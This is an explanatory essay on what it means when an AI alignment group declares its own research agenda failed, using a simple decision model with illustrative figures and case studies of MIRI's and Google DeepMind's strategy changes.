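# What an alignment group's verdict on its own failed research agenda means for other researchers

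## What is a research group saying when it calls its own alignment agenda unsuccessful?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their builders and users intend. Groups in the field usually organise their work into research agendas, which are long programmes with a goal and a set of methods. Occasionally a group gives a public verdict on an agenda it led, saying that it has not succeeded or no longer deserves the group's main effort. Other researchers pay attention to these verdicts because many of them are deciding whether to pursue or fund the same work.

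A research group that calls its own alignment agenda unsuccessful may mean that it ran out of time, that its people are more useful elsewhere, or that it has concluded its goal is impossible. An outsider who hears only that "it didn't work" cannot tell which of these the group means, and so cannot tell whether the verdict affects their own work.

### Alignment research and its deadline

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry behind alignment research to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960, before the field had its name, that we should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals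 and values, and adds that present work tends to concentrate on behaviour. In one common technique, human raters compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer. A model can learn to produce answers that please the raters without acquiring the aim they had in mind.

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to align, so "we failed to align it" means different things depending on a group's conception of alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning a system in this sense is much the same as making it better at its job. Other researchers are concerned with the goals of a future system far more capable than its makers.

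A research agenda is a sustained programme of work with a stated goal, a set of methods and an account of how success would help. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to split the first network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that engineers who understand how a model works could notice, for example, that it is deceiving them. Agent foundations is a very different agenda, consisting of mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed reasoning systems are and how they could be made safe. Not every group has published an agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field, records none for OpenAI, and no named successor to the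 company's former Superalignment effort. Work can also end without anyone explaining why, which gives outsiders even less information than a verdict would.

Many alignment researchers believe they are working against a deadline. Companies may well build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, before anyone knows how to align it. (Many authors refer instead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Casper and colleagues define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans.) A method that arrives after the decisive systems are running may come too late to shape them. An agenda's deadline is therefore the date by which it must deliver to affect how transformative AI turns out. That date probably falls some way before the AI arrives, because developers need time to test a method and build it in. Researchers call a person's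 estimate of the arrival date their "timelines".

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the "field of AI alignment is working under a deadline". He concluded that if work goes slowly enough, a group would do better to drop it for something that has a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems. Casper and colleagues do not endorse any particular date, but they report that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace investment in safety, which is the condition that makes a deadline matter.

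Großmann rejects part of this picture. In his view, it treats alignment as a problem to solve once, after which development can safely continue, whereas safety is a continuing task that changes as AI changes society. If he is right, an agenda that produces results late could still be worth having. The deadline argument needs the further premise that some early systems will have effects that later work cannot undo.

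### The grounds for a verdict

Suppose a group has spent five years on a lie detector for language models, a tool that uses a model's internal activity to detect when the model asserts something it represents as false. The group could now give up for at least five reasons.

The group might say: "The detector is coming along, but we think it needs another fifteen years, and we expect transformative AI in ten." This is failure relative to timelines: the agenda might eventually succeed, but the group expects it to be too late. That judgement depends on two estimates, how long the work will take and how long remains before transformative AI, and a reader can dispute either. Someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years could accept the group's account of its progress and still continue the work. An agenda can also fail in this way while its research is on schedule, if AI progress speeds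 up. *Have we already lost part 1 the plan in 2024* (2026), one researcher's reassessment of the field's prospects, lists faster AI progress and the failure of ambitious technical plans to pay off as separate reasons for worry.

A group might also drop an agenda because of comparative advantage. It could finish the detector, but it has access to unreleased models and ought to be testing those, and a university team could build the detector just as well. A group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than another group would. Suppose that in a year the group could produce either one detector or four audits of unreleased models, and the university team either one detector or one audit. To build a detector, the group would give up four audits and the university team only one. The university team therefore has the comparative advantage in detectors, although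 both teams build them equally fast. A verdict based on this reasoning suggests that another team should take up the agenda, and contains no criticism of it.

A group makes a much stronger claim when it says its agenda failed in principle, meaning that the agenda could not reach its goal with any amount of time or talent. It might say, for example, that no detector of this kind can work because models hold no internal record of what is true for it to read. Großmann makes a claim of this type, though he is criticizing the whole field rather than judging his own work. Part of his case rests on results in computer science, including a proof that no general procedure can decide whether sufficiently expressive systems have a given alignment property.

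Two other grounds often get mixed in with these. One is execution failure, where the idea may be sound but the group carried it out badly. A group might say, "We spent two years training the detector on mislabelled examples, and then our best engineer left." An outsider might reasonably take that as encouragement, since nobody has yet tested the idea fairly.

The other is the judgement that different work would now achieve more for the same effort: "The detector does about what we hoped, but cross-examining models with trick questions catches more lies for each researcher we put on it." This is easy to confuse with comparative advantage, but a claim that one line of work is more productive than another probably holds for most teams if it is true, whereas comparative advantage depends on the team and can be a reason for one to leave an agenda and another to take it up. Smith, Rajamanoharan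 and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team were judging the productivity of their field's work when they speculated in March 2025 that it had over-invested in sparse autoencoders.

Research groups seldom give a single ground when they announce that an agenda has failed. In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares gave slow progress as part of the reason for stopping, and said he did not know whether the project had failed through poor implementation, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the theory. Such uncertainty may be common, because a stalled agenda looks much the same to the people working on it whatever the cause. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell the fundamental problems of their method from the fixable ones. Outsiders are in an even worse position to judge. *Have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom* (2026), the next instalment of the reassessment, names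 several ambitious agendas, including the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments and a mathematical approach called singular learning theory, and finds that none has succeeded in a massive way, although work on each continues. That description is compatible with all five grounds, and also with the possibility that the agendas are fine and need more time.

### How much a verdict covers

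A verdict has a scope as well as a ground. The lie-detector group might be abandoning one method, such as detectors that look for a single internal signal, or the whole agenda of catching lies by reading a model's internals. Or it might think the problem itself is hopeless, and that nobody will ever be able to tell whether an advanced model is honest. Ground and scope vary independently, so the group could think its single-signal method is impossible in principle and the wider agenda is merely slow.

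If nobody can solve the problem, every agenda that depends on solving it fails too. But an agenda can survive the failure of one method if another might work, and the failure of one agenda doesn't rule out solving the problem through another. The scope of a verdict on the problem is also worth checking. Großmann's paper has a very broad title, but he states that he does not think every alignment problem is unsolvable. He writes that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and that the hardness results he cites concern the worst case. He denies that alignment can be reliably guaranteed across open-ended use.

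Verdicts still become broader as people repeat them. Suppose the group writes that single-signal detectors missed most lies. A newsletter reports that the group has abandoned lie detection. Six months later, a funder who read the newsletter remembers it as saying that nobody can tell when a model is lying. Both the newsletter and the funder have dropped a qualifier without any new experimental evidence.

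In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they were putting fundamental research on sparse autoencoders aside for the moment, but that they did not think "no one should work on them". Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued against the wider agenda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The first sentence of the newsletter copy says that DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability", while the same sentence on the website of the publisher, AI Frontiers, mentions only sparse autoencoders. Neither copy explains the difference. Both give the narrower account further down, but a subscriber who read only the first line would have attributed to the team a verdict it had not given. The team was still doing interpretability that December, when its leader, Neel Nanda (2025), described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering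 to more practical aims in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, so the newsletter's broader wording was by then partly right.

Widening a verdict is sometimes justified, but it takes a further argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott give one. They review five techniques that they think disappointed over a decade, and they doubt that anyone could compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation a person can hold in mind without losing the unusual cases where the danger lies. Their verdict covers only that agenda. They still want researchers to try to understand AI, but from the top down, through patterns of activity across many neurons. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, thought some of its evidence should count more widely than DeepMind's team had allowed. He argued that when an obvious technique that involves no interpretability beats a sparse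 autoencoder at a task, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they had thought.

When others cite a group's verdict, they can change the reasons behind it as well as its scope. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* treats DeepMind's decision as a sign that interpretability is harder than people expect, then adds that short timelines leave little room for such changes of course. This turns a result about one method into a point about an agenda and its deadline. A single ambiguous term can also change what a verdict seems to cover. After MIRI's 2020 announcement, *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, a question on the forum LessWrong, originally said that MIRI was giving up its approach to "agent foundations". The poster later changed the phrase to "understanding agency", because "agent foundations" could mean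 either any basic research on agency or the agenda MIRI had published under that name. MIRI was still working on the published agenda.

### What would overturn each ground

One way to identify the reason for a group's verdict is to ask what new information would reverse it. Learning that transformative AI will arrive later than expected would reverse the verdict on an agenda that was only too slow, but not on one that cannot work at all.

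| Ground | What it is relative to | New fact that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow for the deadline (failure relative to timelines) | A date | Transformative AI looks further off, or someone finds a way to do the work faster |
| Outside the group's comparative advantage | A team, compared with other teams | The group's staff or access changes, or the other teams able to do the work disappear |
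| Impossible in principle | Nothing | Someone finds an error in the argument, or shows that the agenda's real goal falls outside its assumptions |
| Execution failure | A team, and how it did the work | A competent second attempt fails in the same way, which points to the idea itself |
| Other work pays better | The alternatives | The alternatives stall or become crowded, or the old agenda produces an unexpected advance |

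The "Nothing" in the third row needs qualifying. An impossibility argument does not depend on who is working or when, but it does depend on its premises, and a proof about every conceivable network may have little bearing on the particular network an engineer wants to check. Evidence that overturns a verdict of execution failure makes the agenda look worse, because the group can no longer blame itself for the failure.

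Some groups say what would change their verdict. Smith and colleagues wrote that they could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if they saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the method's core problems. Most readers of a verdict will have to work this out for themselves. Their timelines, colleagues and alternatives differ from the group's, so they also have to judge which of the group's reasons should persuade them.

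## Which parts of a verdict carry over to other researchers?

Suppose the group with the lie detector gives it up, and a researcher at a university is deciding whether to continue the work. A small model can show which of the group's reasons should matter to her. She compares the value of joining the agenda with the value of the best thing she could do instead, and she estimates the value of joining as

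s × f × b

where

- s is the chance that the problem is soluble at all, by anyone, with unlimited time and talent;
- f is the chance that her team finishes before the deadline, if the problem is soluble;
- b is the benefit of finishing in time.

She multiplies the three because she gets b only if the problem is soluble and her team finishes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who in 2014 began a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on prioritizing research problems, reasoned the same way about tasks that might be impossible. He told a reader in the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that if a task has probability p of being possible, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if success were known to be possible.

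Whether a problem is soluble doesn't depend on who works on it. Two researchers' estimates of s may differ, but they are estimating the same thing, so evidence that changes one estimate should change the other. The value of f depends on the team and its timelines, and is higher for a team that has more engineers or expects transformative AI ten years later. The alternative depends even more on who is choosing, since the group can switch to auditing unreleased models and a university researcher can't. The benefit b is roughly the same for people who care about the same outcomes, so it can stay fixed at 1.

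A group lowers s if it thinks its agenda failed in principle, and lowers its own f if it ran short of time or did the work badly. If it leaves because of comparative advantage or better pay elsewhere, s and f may not have fallen, and only its alternative has improved. That improvement is relevant to an outsider if the same alternative is open to her.

### The same drop for two different reasons

Suppose the group starts with s = 0.3 and f = 0.3, so staying is worth 0.09. After a setback, it cuts one of the two figures to 0.03. The outsider has a stronger team or longer timelines, so her f is 0.5.

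| Illustrative case | s | Group's f | Value to the group | Outsider's f | Value to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Group cuts s | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Group cuts its own f | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The group ends up at 0.009 whether it cut s or its own f, so it has the same reason to stop. For the outsider, it matters which one the group cut. If it was s, she should also cut it, which lowers the agenda's worth to her from 0.15 to 0.015. If it was the group's own f, the agenda is still worth 0.15 to her.

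That difference changes her decision only if her best other project is worth between 0.015 and 0.15. If it is worth 0.05, for example, she should join when the group's trouble was with f and stay away when it was with s. If it is worth 0.2, she should stay away in both cases, and if it is worth 0.01, she should join in both.

She may hear that the group has stopped but not why. If she thinks a cut to s and a cut to f are equally likely, joining is worth the average of 0.015 and 0.15, or about 0.08. If her alternative is worth 0.05, she would join, and half the time that would be a mistake the group could have prevented with an honest email explaining why it stopped.

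She also doesn't have to adopt the group's figure for s. It is one estimate of a shared quantity, made by people who know the work well but may have reasoned badly or wanted an excuse to leave. If their evidence moves her own estimate from 0.3 to 0.1, joining is worth 0.05 to her.

### Slow progress as evidence of difficulty

The two cuts, which the example treats as separate, are often linked in practice. Whether they are depends on why the group cut its own f. If its engineers left, or if AI progress elsewhere brought the deadline closer, the cut has nothing to do with whether lie detectors can work. But if the group cut f because the work had gone slowly, the slowness is also evidence that the problem is very hard or impossible, since no solution would appear for a long time in either case.

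To work out how strong that evidence is, the outsider needs some picture of how hard the problem might have been in the first place. Cotton-Barratt proposed one for problems such as nuclear fusion or the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers), where people don't know the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. He treats each problem as having a threshold D. Work that falls short of D solves nothing, and work that reaches D solves the problem completely. He then assumes that D is log-uniform over some range, meaning that each doubling of effort within the range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

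log(z/x) / log(y/x)

He calls this a box because the distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale. Elsewhere, he describes his models as "quite crude but easy to work with".

Suppose, again for illustration, that the lie-detector problem has a 50% chance of being soluble. If it is soluble, assume its difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years (years of work by one person). A soluble problem then has a 25% chance of falling within each of the four factors of ten in that range. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for not knowing a problem's difficulty is that no factor of ten should hold more than about 30% of the probability, and this distribution meets it.

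The group puts in 100 researcher-years and fails. By the formula, that much effort had a chance of log(100)/log(10,000) = 2/4, or one half, of cracking a soluble problem. It may help to imagine 100 such problems, each with its own group:

- 50 of the problems are insoluble, and 50 are soluble.
- After 100 researcher-years on each, the groups have solved half of the soluble ones, which is 25.
- That leaves 75 unsolved problems, of which 25 are soluble.

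So the chance that an unsolved problem is soluble is 25/75, or 1/3, down from 1/2 before the hundred researcher-years without success. That drop is small compared with the tenfold cut to s in the earlier example. A group that reported only slow progress would have given the outsider no grounds for a cut that large.

The same assumptions give the chance that the next doubling of effort, from 100 to 200 researcher-years, solves a given problem. The 25 soluble problems that remain have difficulties between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years. The chance that one of them can be solved with between 100 and 200 is log(2)/log(100), or about 15%. Only a third of the unsolved problems are soluble, so the overall chance is about 5%.

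| Competent effort without success (researcher-years) | Chance the problem is soluble | Median difficulty if soluble | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 43% | about 320 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 33% | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 20% | about 3,200 | 6.0% |

All the figures in the table are illustrative and come from the same assumptions. Failure alone is weak evidence that a problem is impossible until the failed work covers most of the range. Researchers would have to put in more than 6,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years without success before the chance that the problem can be solved fell to 5%. The last column rises only slightly, but each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Going from 10 to 20 takes ten researcher-years, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a thousand.

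This is why slow progress lowers f more than s. A team that can put in 100 researcher-years before its deadline would have s = 50% and f = 50% if it started fresh, and so a 25% chance of success. If it starts after another group has already spent 100 researcher-years without success, s is 33% and f is only 15%, which gives the 5% in the table. The chance that the problem is soluble has fallen by a third, while the chance of finishing a soluble problem in time has fallen by more than two thirds.

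This complicates the earlier claim that f depends on team and timelines. How much work a team can do before its deadline depends on the team, but the amount of work remaining is the same for everyone, and one group's slow progress is evidence that more remains than expected. This lowers f less for a larger or more patient team. One that can put in 1,000 further researcher-years still has an f of about 52% and an overall chance of about 17%. The outsider in the first example was justified in keeping her f at 0.5 after the group cut its own only if the group's trouble came from its staffing or timelines. If the group slowed down because the work was harder than anyone expected, she should have lowered her f too.

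In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, a follow-up from December 2014, Cotton-Barratt finds guesses about difficulty less troubling than this. He splits tractability into three parts: the chance of eventual success, a factor for how long people may have to wait, and a correction for cases where success is not yet plausible. The waiting factor depends on the logarithm of the remaining difficulty, so a bad guess about it rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten. The effect of the chance of eventual success is not limited in this way, and if the problem is probably impossible it "will kill the tractability". In his analysis, though, extra work mainly brings forward a solution that someone would have reached anyway, and a late solution still does some good. Work that has to meet a deadline may do no good at all if it comes late, so an error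 about the remaining difficulty matters more.

### Effort that was worth less than it cost

The calculation assumes that all 100 of the group's researcher-years were competent work. Suppose the group spent most of that time training on mislabelled examples, so that its work was equivalent to only 10 competent researcher-years. Ten researcher-years had a 25% chance of solving a soluble problem. The groups would therefore have solved 12.5 of the 100 imaginary problems, leaving 87.5, of which 37.5 are soluble. The chance of solubility is then 37.5/87.5, or about 43%, compared with 33% if all the work had been competent.

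People who search for things at sea make the same calculation. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. Search teams failed to find the wreck that year, and failed again in 2010, when they searched a rectangle that oceanographic experts had described as a 95% confidence zone. French accident investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they used the failed searches. They marked 75,000 possible positions on a map and estimated the chance that each search would have missed the wreck at each position. They multiplied each position's probability by these chances, then rescaled the results to add up to one. A position lost nearly all its probability if it had been searched thoroughly, but kept most of it if it had been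 searched badly. In 2011 a new search guided by the map found the wreck within a week.

In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a statistician thought that one of the failed searches, which used underwater microphones to listen for the flight recorders' beacons, had probably passed over the crash site. Anyone who assumed that search could not have missed the beacons would have ruled out the correct location.

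The lie-detector calculation follows the same rule, with "insoluble" treated as a position where no search could find anything. A failed search lowers the probability of only the other positions, and lowers it less if the searchers did a poor job.

Poor execution by the group affects s modestly and a newcomer's chance of success much more. After 100 competent researcher-years, a team that can put in another 100 has the 5% chance worked out above. If the group's 100 years achieved only as much as 10 competent ones, the same team has about a 15% chance, because it can try the solutions that take less work, which the group should have reached but didn't. The difference is proportionally larger for a single researcher-year, which in these illustrative figures has about a 0.07% chance of solving the problem after competent work and about a 0.6% chance after poor work.

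### What to make of other people's failures and departures

A failure may also be evidence against a method without being much evidence about the problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can't tell whether a failure comes from a flawed approach or a hard problem. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and flawed approaches never work. A valid approach tends to succeed quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to an abandoned one. If the solver doesn't know, the best plan includes returning to abandoned approaches.

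If the solver gives up on approach A and then fails with approach B as well, the second failure suggests that the problem is hard. A could have failed on a hard problem even if it was valid, so B's failure makes A look a little more likely to be valid. With the numbers from one of Wu's examples, the chance that A is valid is about 41% when the solver drops it and about 43% after an equal effort on B has failed. The solver's expected rate of success with A still falls, because a hard problem takes longer to solve. In the terms of the model above, A's s has gone up a little and its f has gone down.

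Wu's results also depend on whether "hard" means slow or impossible. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops inventing new approaches after a certain number of failures. If they are merely slow, the solver never stops, because once it has put enough effort into every existing approach to make them all look flawed, their failures are no longer much evidence about the problem. An outsider who wants to bring a new method to an old agenda should therefore care whether the previous group met an obstacle that applies to every method or only exhausted the methods it had.

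Sometimes outsiders see only that a group has abandoned its agenda. *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) models this situation using firms in a market. The market may be good or bad in general, and a firm's product may fail even in a good market. Each firm gradually learns whether it is doing well, and can see which rivals have left but not what they have learned. A rival's exit makes a bad market more likely but doesn't prove that the market is bad, because the rival may have had the wrong product.

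In their model, exits come in waves. One firm leaves, the rest become more pessimistic, and some that were close to leaving follow, until a period passes in which nobody leaves. So if three groups drop an agenda within a few months, the second and third may have been wavering already and left because the first did. The outsider shouldn't assume that each found a new flaw in the agenda. She is better off than the firms in one respect, since research groups often publish their reasons, and she can learn from those whether the trouble was with the market or the product.

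The private part of the decision may even protect a field from error. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006), in *Social learning with private and common values*, consider people who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. If everyone wants exactly the same thing, they can all copy an early mistake and never discover it. If each person also has some private preference, someone will sometimes make an unpopular choice for private reasons, and with enough people the choices eventually reveal the truth. Beliefs can settle on the wrong answer for a long time first, so the result is not very reassuring for a field with a deadline. It still implies that a researcher with unusual skills or poor alternatives can help everyone else by staying with an agenda that most have left.

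### Where the model breaks down

The model counts only complete success, but research usually produces useful results along the way. A lie detector that catches half of all lies is useful, and so are the labelled lies that the group collected to train it. Cotton-Barratt conceded to a reader that an all-or-nothing picture doesn't always suit technical progress. Including partial results can change a decision. If joining is almost sure to yield by-products worth 2% of the full benefit, that adds about 0.02, which is more than the 0.015 left to the outsider after the cut to s in the first example, so she might reasonably join an agenda that she expects to fail.

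Partial results are also evidence, but the calculation leaves them out because it includes only the fact that the group hasn't finished. A group whose detector misses fewer lies every year is in a better position than one with nothing to show, even if both have put in 100 researcher-years. It's hard to say how much better because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, so that progress on the other parts helps very little.

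The values of s and f are guesses. The drop from 1/2 to 1/3 assumes a maximum difficulty of 10,000 researcher-years, and nobody knows the real maximum. If it were 1,000, the same failure would lower the probability that the problem is soluble to 25%, and if it were a million, only to 40%. The starting probability, which the model doesn't supply, matters more. Someone who began at 90% would end at about 82%, and someone who began at 10% would end at about 5%. Both would have halved their odds that the problem is soluble in response to the same news, but they would still disagree almost as much as before.

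The amount of effort is the hardest number for an outsider to get. She can count the names on a group's papers, but she can't see how many of those people worked on the agenda full time, or how much of the work went into code that never ran properly. Suppose she knows only that the competent effort came to between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years. Her estimate of the chance that the problem is soluble then ranges from 43% if the effort was 10 researcher-years to 20% if it was 1,000. Over the same range, the chance that another 100 researcher-years would solve it falls from about 15% to less than 1%. She is therefore moderately unsure whether the problem is soluble, and has almost no idea whether her own team could solve it in time.

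## Why did MIRI give up its main research directions, and did its reasons apply to others?

MIRI has given several verdicts on technical alignment research, and they are easy to confuse. In December 2020 it gave up on one project, most of which was secret. In January 2024 it judged that the whole field was moving too slowly. In the summer of 2024 it parted with the team working on agent foundations. Both its reasons and the amount of research they covered changed over time.

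### The directions begun in 2017

MIRI (2017) told donors it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing the agent foundations agenda it had published three years earlier. Soares (2018) gave the fullest public description of the new work in *2018 Update*.

Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting system may perform very well without anyone knowing how it works or what it is aiming at. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who use birth control. He feared that a powerful AI trained towards one target would likewise pursue another, and he thought systems built on today's principles would be too opaque to align.

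In its new work, the team therefore looked for other ways to build capable systems. It sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which would be transparent from the start and as widely applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or computationally efficient. It also looked for parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, and built software versions of some deep alignment problems so that it could experiment on them. The ideas came from Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein.

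Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to reason about. Such progress is hard to measure, and Soares admitted that for now people would have to judge it mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. He also expected the work to need serial time, because researchers would have to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others.

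He was still optimistic. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but the new directions could use good engineers from many backgrounds. "None of us expect this research to die soon," he wrote.

### What Soares meant by "largely failed"

In December 2019, MIRI still described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, it published Soares's statement that the project had "largely failed". He explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main focus. This is a weaker claim than "failed" suggests, because it concerns how two people should spend most of their time. Someone could accept it and still think the project deserved a small team.

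MIRI acted on something like that view. Some staff set out to rescue the work, others turned to different experiments, and some left because MIRI was moving away from the research that had suited them. Many people there, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. MIRI said it objected to a rescue because it would take time from the search for better plans.

Soares couldn't say whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory. In the earlier model, poor implementation would lower only MIRI's f, a difficult domain would lower everyone's f, and a flawed theory would lower everyone's s for that approach. Because Soares was unsure, an outsider has to give some probability to each explanation.

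Soares judged the project's slowness against how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment looked, but he put no number on either. Readers who expected AGI later than he did therefore couldn't tell whether their date was late enough to change his verdict.

In its announcement, MIRI was also careful not to recommend moving to more popular kinds of alignment research. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and said their disappointment with their own project had not made them less so.

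The verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same post, MIRI named two pieces of related theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, in which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel model reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

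Still, the failure was some evidence about agent foundations. Soares had written in 2018 that the new directions attacked the same sort of problem from new angles, and that people who weren't excited by the older theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. If the trouble in 2020 came from the difficulty of the domain, researchers in agent foundations should have expected it too, but if it came from bad implementation, it was no evidence about their own prospects.

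### From one project to the whole field

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, then announced a much larger change (MIRI, 2024). MIRI now thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It would probably put policy and communications ahead of research, and would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

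Bourgon said MIRI changed direction because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope of persuading people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the US Senate invited Bourgon to a forum on AI risk.

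MIRI thought its new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Its 2024 verdict therefore combines two of the grounds described earlier, that alignment research is too slow for the deadline and that other work would now achieve more. A mathematician outside MIRI with no political contacts may agree that the field is too slow and still doubt that she would achieve more by campaigning.

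MIRI had made a similar point about itself in 2018, when Soares argued that most activity inspired by concern about AGI safety was already outreach and field-building, and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was arguing that few scientists were candidly explaining the danger to the public and that MIRI was well placed to do so.

Lisa Thiergart, who according to Stewart (2024) managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the new priorities, and MIRI printed her dissent as a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push on communications and policy, but thought research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" over the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus. She did not expect much success with regulation within one to three years, and thought MIRI could do more by giving government scientists and AI companies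 better technical arguments.

Thiergart wanted MIRI to do research that would support safety standards and regulation, including theory that drew on its experience with agent foundations, rather than carry on as before. She founded and led MIRI's technical governance team, and later left. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes her next major project as planning AI data centres that could withstand attacks by foreign states. Her dissent therefore gives little support to the 2017 directions. It shows that someone could share much of MIRI's alarm and still disagree about what its staff did best.

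### Nine years, or fifty-two

Another footnote to the MIRI update reports a poll of most of the organisation's researchers in autumn 2023. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6. Most expected it in under ten years, but one researcher said 52, which raised the mean considerably. If ten people had replied, for example, the mean without that answer would be about 10.4 years.

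The poll shows that MIRI's researchers did not all have the same timelines. But to conclude that the field is too slow, MIRI also needed an estimate of how long the research would take, and the update doesn't give one. The closest is a staff reply in the comments, which mentions the claim that "we're very likely generations away from solving alignment" as one that policymakers would struggle to verify. If the work takes generations, even 52 years may not be enough, and people with quite different timelines should reach the same verdict, whereas if it takes fifteen years, the verdict depends on their timelines. Outsiders deciding whether MIRI's reasoning applies to them should therefore first ask whether they agree with MIRI about the pace of the research.

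### A solvable problem and too little time to solve it

Yudkowsky (2022) thought alignment was achievable in principle, even though his *AGI Ruin* is a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Before starting the list, he wrote, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thought that if people had a textbook from one hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that actually work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

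Yudkowsky suspected that alignment depends on simple tricks that are easy to use once someone has found them. His example was the switch from sigmoids to ReLUs, two kinds of function used inside neural networks. A ReLU just replaces negative numbers with zero. The switch made deep networks much easier to train, but the field took a long time to make it. Yudkowsky thought the alignment problem was soluble, but that researchers had almost no chance of solving it before the deadline.

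According to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They preferred that people first enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Their objection concerned ability as well as time, so it might discourage even a researcher with very long timelines. But they expected the smarter people to have a real chance, so they were not claiming that alignment is impossible in principle.

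Commenters asked why MIRI did not fund work on enhancement if it believed this. MIRI replied that encouraging others to do such work would probably make more sense than doing it itself. One sceptic argued that embryo selection would take decades or generations, so it could not compete with AI development either. Enhancement, which Soares and Yudkowsky prefer, would help only if governments first halted AI development for long enough. Whether a halt would restore the lost time is a separate question.

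### Ten to twenty people

The most detailed challenge to MIRI's pessimism is a comment on the 2024 update. The commenter thought researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. As far as the commenter could tell, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared similar basic assumptions. The commenter therefore did not consider their failure overwhelming evidence that the situation was doomed.

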